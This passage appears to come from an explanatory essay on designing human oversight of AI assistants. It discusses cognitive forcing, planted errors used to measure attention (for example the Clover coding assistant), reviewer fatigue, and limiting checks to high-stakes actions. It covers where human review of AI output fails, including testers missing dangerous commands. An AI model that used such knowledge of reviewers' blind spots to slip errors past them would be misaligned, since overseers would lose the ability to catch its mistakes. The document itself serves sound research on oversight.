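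Nobody in the experiment used such a display, so its effect on error detection is unknown. Related work suggests that it might make checking easier. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers who used AI-generated tests to evaluate AI-written code reported significantly less mental demand and effort. Their lower reported workload doesn't show that they evaluated the code more accurately.

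The list of gaps also has to come from a reliable source. An agent that overlooks refunds when it writes the code may overlook them again when it lists what it hasn't tested. A separate list of requirements from the user would be safer, though it takes time to write.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing requires or encourages people to think about a problem before they see or accept the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe several versions. People can record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or choose whether and when to see it. The software can also prompt people making an important decision to say what evidence would change their minds.

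*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early demonstration, concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the person. Both studies concern decisions made with AI advice, whereas an agent that finishes a task in the background gives the person less opportunity to decide first.

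Recording an answer before seeing the AI's should also reduce anchoring, which affected people in the forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues. However, someone who forms a wrong opinion first may be harder to persuade when the AI is right. A fair test of cognitive forcing therefore has to count both the correct AI answers that people reject and the wrong ones they accept.

The method could be particularly useful for catching omissions. If Maya wrote "review goes ahead, ask for budget figures" before opening a draft to Tom, she could compare the draft with her note. A physician could do the same by noting possible diagnoses before opening an AI draft. The studies of AI-drafted replies didn't test this use.

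The extra thinking takes time. If Maya spent half a minute on notes for each of 100 messages, she would spend 50 minutes, as much time as she lost to one missed cancellation in the earlier example. The notes would have to prevent about one such error per 100 messages to save as much time as they take. People may also resist the extra work. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

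### Planting errors to measure attention

A system can occasionally produce a deliberate mistake and record whether the person catches it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built such attention checks into a coding assistant called Clover. For example, when a student needed to increase a counter, Clover might suggest code that decreased it. Students failed the check if they accepted the suggestion unchanged.

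The researchers tested Clover with 55 students in a programming course, who didn't know about the planted suggestions. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more attention checks (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.26).

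Failing more attention checks was only weakly correlated with the finished program passing fewer tests (−0.17). A student may accept a bad line and fix it later, or reject every planted error and still misunderstand the task.

Noticing an error doesn't always lead to correction either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI rating was wrong, compared with 17% of cases where it was correct.

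People often make decisions about automation without knowing how likely a person is to notice an error in time. A company can estimate this by planting errors deliberately. If it planted 50 wrong calendar changes and users caught 30, it would estimate a 60% chance of noticing, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The estimate would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were about as hard to notice. The company would also have to stop planted changes from taking effect, so that the ones users missed didn't cause harm.

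Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. If employees learned to recognize the planted errors, their scores could improve while they continued to miss real ones.

Hutchison and colleagues measured attention but didn't test whether the checks improve it. They propose giving students feedback as future work. Performance improved after feedback in the silent-defect experiment, which gives some reason for optimism, but practice could explain the improvement and any benefit might be brief.

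### When more checking makes people tired

The main objection to adding more checks is that checking is tiring. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 60 people doing Python programming tasks. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, they compared working unaided with three ways of using the same AI model. They measured "verification load", the work of checking and repairing AI output, by combining signs such as failed runs, pauses and rewritten code.

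AI help reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue increased during the tasks, partly because of the effort of checking the AI's output. Someone tired from checking routine output may have less attention left to notice an error.

The study didn't vary the number of checks, so it can't show how much an extra prompt or planted error would tire people. Pauses and failed runs are also common when a task is hard, and hard tasks can be stressful whether or not there is AI output to check. The objection is still plausible, because *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when people were trying to understand code, regardless of its length or their experience. They had to both understand the code and compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

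Designers can reserve checks for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which each action referred to a reviewer uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and referring every action can be less safe than referring only some. The study used real data on risky actions but simulated the reviewers' fatigue, so it doesn't show how many checks a real person can handle.

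An invented example shows why checking only some actions can work better than checking them all. Suppose Maya's assistant takes 100 actions a day and gets 5% of them wrong. Five of the actions are high-stakes, and she loses 50 minutes if one of those is wrong, compared with one minute for any of the other 95. If she checks only the five and catches 80% of their errors, she avoids losing an average of 10 minutes a day. If she checks all 100 but catches only 30% of the errors, she avoids losing about five minutes and spends far more time checking.

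An interface that only rarely has people check an action still has to show them what the action will affect, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The software also has to identify which actions are high-stakes. Deleting a database is obviously high-stakes, but cancelling a one-hour meeting looks routine unless the assistant has a record that Maya spent weeks arranging it. She could mark such meetings in advance. Requiring her approval for anything sent to colleagues would also cover meetings she forgot to mark, but would interrupt her more often.
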